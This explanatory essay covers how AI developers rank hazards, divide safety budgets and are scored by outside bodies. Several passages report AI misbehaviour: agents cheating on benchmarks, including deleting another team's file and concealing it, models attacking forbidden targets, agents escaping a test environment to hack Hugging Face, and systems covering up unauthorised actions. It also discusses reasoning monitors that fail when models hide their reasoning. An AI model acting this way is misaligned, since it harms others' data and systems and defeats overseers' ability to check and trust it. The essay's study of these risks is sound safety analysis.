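If developers took every possible catastrophe seriously, they might never work on anything else. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to use magical powers to harm an enormous number of people unless you hand over your wallet. You think this is almost certainly a lie, but the stranger can always name a number so large that the expected harm outweighs the loss of your wallet.

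A risk register can have the same problem. A hazard with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths a year, eight times that of the rare catastrophe in the first example. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is 8. No one has evidence that could tell those two probabilities apart, so the ranking would depend on a guess. The optimiser's curse makes this worse, because the hazards with the most uncertain scores are the most likely to reach the top by mistake.

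Ord and colleagues' correction need not make the problem worse, even though every argument that a hazard is harmless has some chance of being wrong, because the correction also depends on how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument failed. That probability is still close to zero for the stranger's magical powers, but not for a virus designed with the help of AI, since viruses have caused pandemics before and people have tried to build biological weapons.

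*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives a more direct answer. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned that it might be unsafe to launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, but the launch decision couldn't wait for them. On this view, even a modest probability of very large harm justifies precautions. The essay accepts that this principle would forbid almost anything if applied to every tiny probability, but argues that the probabilities people give for AI disasters are very far from tiny.

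This is right about the main hazards. The Delphi experts gave probabilities above 10%, and even the lowest forecasting estimate, 0.01%, is a hundred times the one in a million in the example above. But this doesn't settle which of the less familiar hazards deserve attention, or how much. A developer still needs a rule that keeps unlikely catastrophes on the list and limits the effort spent on them.

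### Ways to protect the tail

The easiest remedy is to add a separate column for extreme outcomes. Beside each hazard's score, the team writes the probability of an outcome beyond some fixed level, such as 10,000 deaths. The team then sorts the list once by score and once by this probability, and looks more closely at any hazard near the top of either list. In the Delphi results, this column would separate weapons from false information, which have nearly the same average severity. It would also have forced the UK's assessors to consider how bad a new disease could get.

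The column needs a narrow definition of catastrophe, ideally one for each kind of harm. Saeri and colleagues' broad definition would flag 18 of 24 risks at a 10% cut-off, which wouldn't narrow the list much. The team should also write down what its estimate is based on and how likely that basis is to be wrong.

**A severity floor**, a stronger measure, sets a minimum priority for any hazard that could reach the top severity level, however unlikely it is. NVIDIA's preliminary stage works roughly this way for frontier models. Jackson and colleagues describe an even stricter approach, modelled on the treaties that ban chemical weapons and landmines, in which some risks are intolerable and developers must rule them out instead of managing them.

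The main attraction of a floor is that it doesn't depend on an unreliable probability. But this also leaves it most exposed to the objection that an imaginative assessor can connect almost any hazard to a million deaths. In addition, a hazard just below the top level gets no protection from the floor, while one that barely reaches it gets as much as a hazard that could end the world. A floor is therefore better for deciding which hazards must have a proper review than how many people should work on them.

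The team can exclude far-fetched hazards by requiring a written pathway from the model to the harm, with steps that specialists in the subject find believable. Unlike OpenAI's measurability test, this requirement allows risks that nobody can measure yet. The first task for such a risk would be to develop a way to measure it.

Some teams may prefer to ignore any hazard below a set probability, such as one in a million a year. This excludes far-fetched threats, like those from a stranger who claims magical powers, but the result depends on how the team divides up its hazards. Twenty routes to the same pandemic, each with a 1 in 2 million chance a year, would all fall below the cut-off, although together they have a 1 in 100,000 chance. The team should apply the cut-off to the catastrophe as a whole.

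**A reserved budget** deals with this drawback most directly. The developer sets aside a fixed share of its safety effort for unlikely catastrophes and allocates the rest by its usual method. Because the share is fixed, an invented number can't divert more effort than that, however large it is. For example, a manager with twelve people might reserve two. At least two people would then be looking for any catastrophe that the ordinary scores had ranked too low, and the developer would lose only a sixth of its effort if every estimate for these catastrophes turned out to be worthless.

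The size of the reserve is a matter of judgment, and the manager should treat it as a minimum. If the two people find good evidence that a catastrophe is more likely than anyone thought, it should compete for the other ten people's time as well. If they find several independent reasons to think it is impossible, they should move on to the next catastrophe on the list.

A reserve does the most good when its owners use it to investigate hazards. Ord and colleagues observe that governments spend large sums assessing the risk of asteroid impacts, even though experts put the yearly chance of a large one at about one in a billion. Studying a hazard usually costs much less than defending against it, and the results can show whether the low probability estimate was right. An AI developer could test whether a model hides its abilities, or hire an outside group to look for flaws in a safety argument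 before the developer relies on it.

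## Turning a ranking into a budget

A developer that has ranked its hazards and set aside a reserve for unlikely catastrophes still has to divide the rest of its money and staff. The natural approach, starting with the largest risk and working down the list, can waste much of the budget because the size of a risk doesn't show how much an extra dollar would reduce it.

Suppose a developer estimates the expected harm of three risks at 100, 40 and 10 units a year. The first million dollars spent on each would reduce that harm by 1, 8 and 5 units, respectively. With a budget of two million dollars, the developer would remove about 2 units by spending it all on the largest risk, but 13 by spending a million on each of the other two.

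The marginal risk reduction, as economists would call it, is the amount of risk that one more unit of effort removes. It can be small even for a large risk, either because nobody knows how to reduce that risk or because the developer has already taken the measures that work best.

Setting a budget requires measuring harm in real quantities, such as expected deaths or dollars lost, because a one-point drop on a rating scale can represent very different amounts of harm.

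### Diminishing returns

The first million usually pays for the most effective measures, so later millions do less. Suppose each further million spent on the two smaller risks removes half as much as the one before, while the largest risk keeps falling slowly:

| Size of risk | First million | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
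| 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 |

The best plan is to spend each million wherever it removes the most. Another option is to spend in proportion to expected harm, which is how Saeri and colleagues summarise ISO's advice. The results depend on the size of the budget:

| Budget | All on the largest risk | In proportion to size | Best plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 million | 2 | 6.3 | 13 |
| $5 million | 5 | 14.3 | 21.5 |
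| $15 million | 15 | 30 | 31.8 |

With a budget of $2 million or $5 million, the best plan spends nothing on the largest risk. With $15 million, it spends $8 million or $9 million there, because the developer has already made the cheap improvements elsewhere. At that budget, spending in proportion to the size of each risk is almost as good as the best plan. A small safety team therefore loses more by following the ranking than a large one does.

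Returns don't always diminish, though. If an attacker can steal a model through any of ten weak points, closing nine of them may barely lower the risk. Suppose each costs a million dollars to close, and the risk falls by 50 units only once all ten are closed. A manager who judges each million dollars separately would never start, because closing the first weak point removes no risk. But the whole project removes 5 units per million dollars, which is better than most of the options in the first table. Managers should evaluate projects like this as a whole.

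In practice, all these figures would be guesses. The optimiser's curse applies to them too, so the project with the highest estimated reduction per dollar is probably slightly worse than its estimate. Rough guesses are still enough to tell 8 units from 1.

### Mitigations that overlap or fail together

Ranking mitigations by how much risk each removes is better than ranking hazards by size, but it can still produce a bad budget. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) compares two common pieces of advice. One is to choose the set of activities with the greatest total benefit. The other is to rank the activities and fund them from the top until the money runs out. Cox shows that the two conflict when the risk reductions are uncertain and correlated, as they often are, and that funding by rank then fails to get the most benefit for the money.

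Overlap between mitigations is the simplest way for a ranking to fail. Suppose a developer can afford two of three mitigations. On their own, two filters would remove 60 and 58 units of risk, and a limit on the model's tools would remove 40. The filters mostly catch the same dangerous requests, so together they remove only 70 units. The tool limit works independently of both filters, so pairing it with the better filter removes 100.

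| Mitigations funded | Units removed |
| --- | --- |
| Both filters | 70 |
| Better filter and tool limit | 100 |
| Weaker filter and tool limit | 98 |

A developer that funds the top two items on its list gets the worst of the three possible pairs.

Mitigations can also share a weakness. Suppose two monitors both read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. There is a 60% chance that this reasoning stays honest enough to be useful, in which case each monitor removes 50 units. Otherwise neither removes anything. An unrelated safeguard has a 50% chance of removing 50 units. The expected reductions are 30, 30 and 25, so the two monitors rank first.

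| Safeguards funded | Expected reduction | Chance of removing nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both monitors | 60 | 40% |
| One monitor and the unrelated safeguard | 55 | 20% |

A developer that cares only about the average should still buy both monitors. One that needs to keep risk below a fixed limit might prefer to give up 5 expected units and halve the chance of total failure. Investors diversify for the same reason, and Cox recommends borrowing their portfolio optimisation methods.

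The shared weakness in this example is real. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These changes weaken every safeguard that depends on reading a model's reasoning.

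A developer choosing a portfolio of four projects out of ten has only 210 combinations to compare, which a spreadsheet can do. Estimating the overlaps takes more work, since ten projects form 45 pairs. A shortcut is to fund the best project, re-estimate what each of the others would add, and repeat. In the filter example, the weaker filter would add only 10 units once the better one was in place, so the tool limit would come next. The shortcut can miss projects that work only in combination, such as an alarm and a team to respond to it.

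One mitigation may also reduce several risks. Saeri and colleagues note that aligning a model, securing its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or filtering its inputs could in principle make many kinds of harm less likely or less severe. A team that looks for the best fix for each hazard in turn may overlook a measure that lowers each of four risks by 3 units, because it isn't the best fix for any one of them.

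### The "worst things first" debate

In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published *Unfinished Business*, in which about 75 of its managers and experts compared 31 environmental problems. They found that the agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the experts' estimates of risk. For example, the experts ranked radon gas in homes among the most serious causes of cancer on the list, but the EPA put far more effort into hazardous waste sites, which the experts ranked lower.

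The EPA's Science Advisory Board responded in 1990 with *Reducing Risk*, which advised the agency to target the opportunities for the greatest risk reduction. The greatest risks don't necessarily offer the greatest reductions, but this distinction is easy to lose when the main product of the exercise is a ranked list of problems.

*Worst Things First?* (Finkel and Golding, 1994) collects arguments for and against ranking. Supporters thought ranking would move money away from whatever had most recently frightened the public. The biologist Barry Commoner wanted the EPA to prevent pollution by changing how industry makes things, instead of ranking pollutants and managing each one. The sociologist Robert Bullard objected that national totals don't show who bears a risk. A hazard that looks moderate for the whole country may fall mostly on a few poor or minority neighbourhoods.

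Bullard's objection also applies to budgets based on marginal risk reduction. A developer could remove the most total harm by protecting English speakers, whose requests its filters handle well, while leaving users of other languages with most of the remaining risk. If the developer cares about how risk is distributed, it needs a separate rule, because total harm doesn't measure that.

The argument for starting with the largest risk is that the same percentage cut removes more from it. A measure that cuts a risk by a tenth removes 10 units from a risk of 100 but only 1 unit from a risk of 10. A team that knows nothing about which measures work should probably look first for ones that reduce its largest risks. But it shouldn't keep funding work on the largest risk after that search has failed.

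The best evidence that costs matter as much as size comes from public health and safety. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, gathered estimates for 587 measures in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved. The median was $42,000, but it varied enormously by type:

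| Type of measure | Median cost per life-year saved |
| --- | --- |
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Injury prevention | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2.8 million |

In a follow-up, Tengs and John Graham looked at 185 of these measures, which cost the country about $21 billion a year. They calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year, roughly doubling the number prevented.

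That figure has two problems. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling later pointed out that many of the most expensive environmental rules in the data had never taken effect, so there was no money to redirect. Counting life-years also leaves out damage to ecosystems, which some of the rules aimed to prevent. But neither problem accounts for costs that range from less than zero to billions of dollars. AI developers have no comparable table for their safeguards, and no reason to assume that the costs vary less.

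### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A popular way to bring costs into the ranking is to judge each problem by its importance, tractability and neglectedness. Charities and funders in the effective altruism movement use the method to compare causes, and many people who fund AI safety learned it there. The careers charity 80,000 Hours writes it as a product of three fractions:

Good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

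The first fraction is importance, the second is tractability and the third is neglectedness. The middle terms cancel out, which leaves the good done per extra dollar, or marginal risk reduction. Here are the three risks from the start of this section, with some assumptions about current spending:

| Size of risk | Current spending | Units removed by solving 1% | % solved by 1% more spending | % increase from an extra $1 million | Units removed |
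| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | $10 million | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 40 | $2 million | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50 | 8 |
| 10 | $1 million | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 5 |

The method is useful when the final column is hard to guess directly. A team may have a fair idea of how large a problem is and how much people already spend on it, so the team only has to estimate tractability.

The most common mistake is to count neglectedness twice. If someone asks experts how much good an extra million dollars would do, their answers already account for what others are spending. Multiplying those answers by neglectedness would turn 1, 8 and 5 into 10, 400 and 500, and move the smallest risk from second place to first.

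People also treat neglect as a reason to fund a problem without asking why it is neglected. A problem may get little money because others overlooked it or because they tried and failed. The neglectedness fraction has to include everyone's spending. A developer that counts only its own spending might conclude that ordinary cybersecurity is neglected, even though a whole industry works on it.

Many users replace the fractions with ratings from 1 to 5 and multiply those. This brings back all the problems of arithmetic on ordinal scales, and the terms no longer cancel, so the result isn't an estimate of anything. Others apply the method to areas that are too broad. Biosecurity may score highly as a field and still contain projects that aren't worth funding.

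### Funding what is easy to measure

A team that takes tractability seriously can make the opposite mistake to "worst first" by filling its budget with work that is sure to produce results, whether or not those results matter much.

The advice developers receive shows signs of this. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) extracted 831 proposed mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. Testing and auditing was the most common kind, with 127 entries. The documents rarely mentioned ways to align a model with human values, although the researchers consider this fundamental to preventing catastrophe. They warn that these counts don't measure how important the mitigations are or how often companies use them, and that their method favours observable actions over conditions such as a good safety culture.

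Many of the proposals also didn't say which risk they would reduce. In the later paper version, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) report that seven of the 13 documents explicitly matched mitigations to risks, two did so only by implication and four didn't at all. Nobody can estimate a measure's marginal risk reduction without knowing which risk it is for.

The most detailed attempt to rank safety research by both importance and tractability comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers about 105 areas of technical work. For importance, experts rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated how far they agreed that an extra $10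 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a score for promise. These are the four highest scores, with three lower ones for comparison:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 |
| Testing for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 |
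| Testing for deception and scheming | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 |
| Securing model weights and keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.6 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.0 |

The experts thought that controlling access was as important as testing for deception, but its promise score is a third lower because they doubted that $10 million would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues say that their definition puts slow or expensive research at a disadvantage. Separately from the ranking, they list the important but difficult areas and recommend that funders start larger, coordinated security programmes over two to five years.

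The definition of tractability also includes measurable progress, which puts areas where progress is hard to measure at a disadvantage. This may partly explain why nine of the top 15 areas are about evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm. Theoretical research ranked near the bottom. An evaluation that finds a dangerous ability lowers the risk only if somebody acts on the result.

The scores are fragile. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 responded, and they rated about five areas each on average. Only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have fallen to third place. The experts chose areas they knew, so some were probably rating their own work. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check because the survey was anonymous. All but one of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable, which is encouraging if they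 were impartial.

The answers are also nearly two years old, since the survey closed in March 2025. A funder could still use the list to find candidates and then ask people outside each area what a specific project would change.

### The move to near-term interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network. They have found it hard to choose between work that could produce useful results soon and work toward a larger result that may never arrive.

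Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that over the past year the team had shifted its focus to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic research on how models think and generalise.

This is partly because the need has become more urgent. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and its written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide.

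The team has also changed its view of which work is tractable. Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while work on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text is progressing well. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring its products, though the team doesn't think the tools are reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, for reasons its leader describes in a talk (Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). The team had spent the first half of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a model's activity into simpler features. It measured progress by how well the technique reconstructed the model, and learned little about whether the technique was useful. When the team tried practical tasks, it found that sparse autoencoders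 were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but much simpler methods were better at detecting a concept researchers already had in mind.

Nanda now recommends "proxy tasks" that researchers can test today and that resemble what they will eventually need to do. A researcher can follow a hunch, but should check after about two weeks whether it has led to anything that such a task can confirm. This is a good defence against self-deception, but it makes the team's results depend on how well it chooses tasks. A task that resembles the real problem in today's models may not do so in later ones.

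People who still want a full explanation of why a method works mainly worry that, without one, researchers won't know when the method is about to stop working. An OpenAI researcher argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that future systems will probably be very different from current ones, so safety researchers need knowledge that carries over. The essay compares using a method without knowing why it works to fixing software by changing settings at random until the fault disappears.

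The same essay argues that progress towards full understanding is fast enough to measure. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen large components, called attention heads, to explain one simple behaviour in a small model. OpenAI's newer method can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts, though in models the team trained specially to be easier to understand. The essay concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, and that full understanding may be impossible.

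New evidence can quickly change an estimate of tractability. In 2023, a project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons. Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that preliminary checks of a newer model left about 2% to 4% unexplained (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*). The essay calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figure depends on what counts as one explanation. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that neurons are predictable and that researchers can describe them concisely. These results make it look more achievable to know whether a model is deceiving people, though that isn't the same as knowing what individual neurons do.

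Reasonable people disagree about whether to fund long-term or near-term work because the answer depends on a probability that nobody can estimate precisely enough. Suppose long-term work on a full explanation of models would remove 100 units of risk if it succeeded in time, and the same money spent on near-term work would certainly remove 4. If the chance of success in time is 5%, the long-term work is slightly better, with an expected reduction of 5 units, but at 3% the near-term work is better.

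Anthropic's choice seems reasonable because it has urgent incidents to investigate and access to the models involved. It would be more worrying if every team made the same choice. When the OpenAI essay appeared in December 2025, one reader welcomed OpenAI and Google DeepMind taking different approaches, and others wanted to keep ambitious work as part of a wider portfolio. With Anthropic's move, two of the three companies' teams now favour near-term work. Outside funders should take this into account, because the next dollar for long-term work may now do more good than when Anthropic was funding more of it.

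### What the Delphi experts expected mitigations to achieve

For whole categories of AI risk, the closest thing to a large set of estimates of marginal risk reduction comes from the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. Besides business as usual, the experts considered a scenario in which organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. In that scenario, the chance of catastrophe by 2030 fell for every risk. It fell by 8 to 10 percentage points for four risks, shown here with power centralisation for comparison:

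| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Fall in points | Fall as a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | About 45% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | About 60% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | About 45% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 8 | About 45% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | About 40% |

Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

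A larger fall in a risk doesn't necessarily mean that money spent on it would do more good. Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons for the larger falls. The experts may have thought these risks were easier to reduce, they may have known of mitigations already under way, or the risks may have had further to fall, since a risk that starts at 6% can't drop by 10 points. The study can't separate these explanations because the experts estimated only the chance of harm in each scenario, not how well any particular measure would work.

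The table suggests that a high starting level isn't the whole explanation. Power centralisation started slightly higher than competitive dynamics but fell less. This is weak evidence, because different groups of experts rated the two risks and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

The scenario also has no stated cost, so nobody can convert a fall of 10 points into a reduction per dollar. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that a figure such as a share of GDP would sway the answers, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. One expert may have pictured a few million dollars of extra testing and another a worldwide system of regulation.

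Tractability also depends on who is spending the money. In their comments, the experts attributed much of the remaining risk to economic structure. For instance, the companies that build AI are often best placed to collect its benefits, which concentrates power further. A developer's safety engineers can't do much about that, but a government might, through competition law and labour policy. A developer could reasonably give power centralisation a small share of its engineering budget, but that would be a poor reason for a government to ignore it.

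### Severe risks that nobody can yet reduce

Some large risks have no known mitigation that justifies the effort. If a team multiplies importance by tractability, these risks score near zero and get little or no budget, even though they may be the most dangerous. Saeri and colleagues suggest that such risks may need a different response, such as restricting deployment, pausing the development of the most advanced models or helping society adapt.

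A developer can compare a restriction with its other options by counting lost sales as a cost. Suppose the risk of 100 units in the first example comes from a model's skill in biology, and further safeguards remove only 1 unit per million dollars. If the developer offered the biology features only to vetted laboratories, it might remove 60 units and lose $20 million in sales. The restriction would then remove 3 units per million dollars, three times as many as further safeguards. The benefit would be smaller if users could get the same help from a rival's model.

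Safety teams often can't make this comparison, because lost sales don't come out of their budget. A manager with $2 million for mitigations can't decide to give up $20 million in revenue. The people who set the safety budget should therefore also be able to delay or restrict a release, or at least propose it directly to someone who can.

The other option is to buy information. Suppose a developer has $5 million and two possible safeguards against a severe risk, each costing $4 million. One would remove 30 units and the other would do nothing, and the team has no idea which is which. If it picks one at random, it removes 15 units on average, and it can spend the remaining million on the risk of 40 to remove another 8, for a total of 23. If it instead spends that million on an experiment that identifies the right safeguard 90% of the time, it removes 27 units on average, so the experiment is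 the better use of the million even though it doesn't reduce any risk directly.

The experiment is valuable only because its result could change the decision. If the team were already 95% sure which safeguard worked, a contrary result would lower its confidence only to about 68%. It would still choose the same safeguard, so the million dollars would be better spent elsewhere. Teams can apply the same check to the evaluations that O'Brien and colleagues' experts rated so highly. Before paying for one, a team can write down what it would do after each possible result. If the plan is the same every time, the evaluation won't help with that decision.

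## How outside bodies score AI developers

Customers, investors and regulators seldom see how a developer ranks its hazards or divides its safety budget, but they can look up developer ratings. A developer rating is a grade or percentage that an outside body gives a company after scoring it on a list of criteria. Three of these ratings use very different evidence. The Future of Life Institute mainly grades what companies disclose about their practices, the nonprofit SaferAI scores the commitments in their safety frameworks, and the security startup Gray Swan tests how their models behave.

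### Grades for disclosed practice

For the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gathered company documents, research papers, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026. It also sent a 35-question survey to the nine companies, and five answered. Its staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains and passed it to a panel of seven experts.

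The experts graded companies in the domains they knew about, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and decided for themselves how much each indicator counted within a domain. The institute averaged their grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domains:

| Company | Score | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
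| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

The Index's letter grades exaggerate some very small differences. One passage gives OpenAI a C+, but a C+ requires 2.3 points and OpenAI has 2.28, so the C is probably right. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points. If four experts graded a domain, one of them could add about that much to a company's overall score by giving it a B there instead of a C.

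Four companies' grades fell after the winter edition, but their practices didn't necessarily get worse. The institute had added two indicators, on military use and responses to serious incidents, and one expert had joined the panel. For the first time, xAI also didn't answer the survey. The experts had more substantial complaints about xAI too, including reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

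The six domains count equally, so ten indicators on information sharing carry the same total weight as four on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety. Without that domain, the overall score of Anthropic, the leading company, would be about 2.9, a B-. Whether Anthropic looks mediocre or fairly good therefore depends partly on how much a reader thinks those plans should count.

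The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't tell a careless company from a secretive one. It has to assume that official reports are true, and it leaves out some important practices, such as spending on security for model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. Its expert graders also disagreed where evidence was missing. Some found little to evaluate on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far apart the experts were.

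### Scores for written commitments

SaferAI's rating is much narrower and covers developers' safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks in their review on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets one of seven scores on each criterion, from 0% if it doesn't mention the criterion to 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

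The criteria have fixed weights, and their four groups count equally. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%.

| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median | Peer ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
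| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic's lead depends on the weights. If governance counted half as much as each of the other groups, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 32%. Readers can calculate this themselves, but they can't do the same for the Index because each expert's weights are private. Stelling and colleagues also publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can see where it lost marks and a critic can dispute a particular judgment.

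The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it copied the best commitment any company had made on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 90% for audits and 10% for protecting whistleblowers, and another scores the reverse. Both average 50%, but the ceiling is 90%. Across all 65 criteria the ceiling is 54%, three times the median score, so most companies could greatly improve their frameworks by copying commitments others have already made. The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest in governance, where developers can adopt practices from banks and nuclear operators. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, perhaps because nobody has yet developed good methods for analyzing the risks of advanced AI.

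The 54% is probably a little too high. It combines 65 scores, each the highest of twelve judgments, so it tends to include scoring errors in the companies' favour, which is another example of the optimiser's curse. Also, 16 of these highest scores came from companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues class as leading developers. A company with less capable models may find an ambitious commitment easier to publish because it faces less pressure to act on it.

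A framework score also doesn't measure whether a company keeps its commitments. xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document usually used to report them. The score doesn't measure whether the commitments are adequate, either. A company can earn marks for defining a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, while a company with careful private procedures will score badly if its framework is vague.

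### Tests of what models do

Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It reports how models perform on 17 benchmarks rather than assessing documents. The benchmarks cover subjects such as resistance to requests for help with chemical weapons, sycophancy, and attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

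The benchmark that drew the most press coverage measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, including workplaces, with five runs of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

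These are the results for eight of the 20 models:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

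The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. According to Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026), open-weight models, which anyone can download, generally did badly.

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Even the rates for Neon and Hydrogen differ by a factor of more than two, though Gray Swan dates its reports on them six days apart. A single grade for Google DeepMind would hide these differences. A business that wants an agent to manage its files needs the cheating rate for the model it plans to use.

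The rates are averages over 25 scenarios, so each scenario contributes up to four percentage points. A model could score 4% by cheating every time in one scenario and never in the others, or by cheating occasionally in many. A buyer whose work looks nothing like that one scenario might accept the first pattern but should worry more about the second.

The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, gives the main reason to care about such tests. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August that offers some support, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But a low cheating rate on one test doesn't guarantee good conduct on another. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in the table. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*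 (2026) found that an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, attacked forbidden targets more often than two older OpenAI models. OpenAI may have improved the model in between, or the two tests may measure different tendencies.

Cheating is also hard to count. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and proposes planting loopholes in tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. AISI uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

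Tests of released models reveal little about what happens inside a company. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they can examine how a developer uses its models internally.

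### Why the ratings disagree

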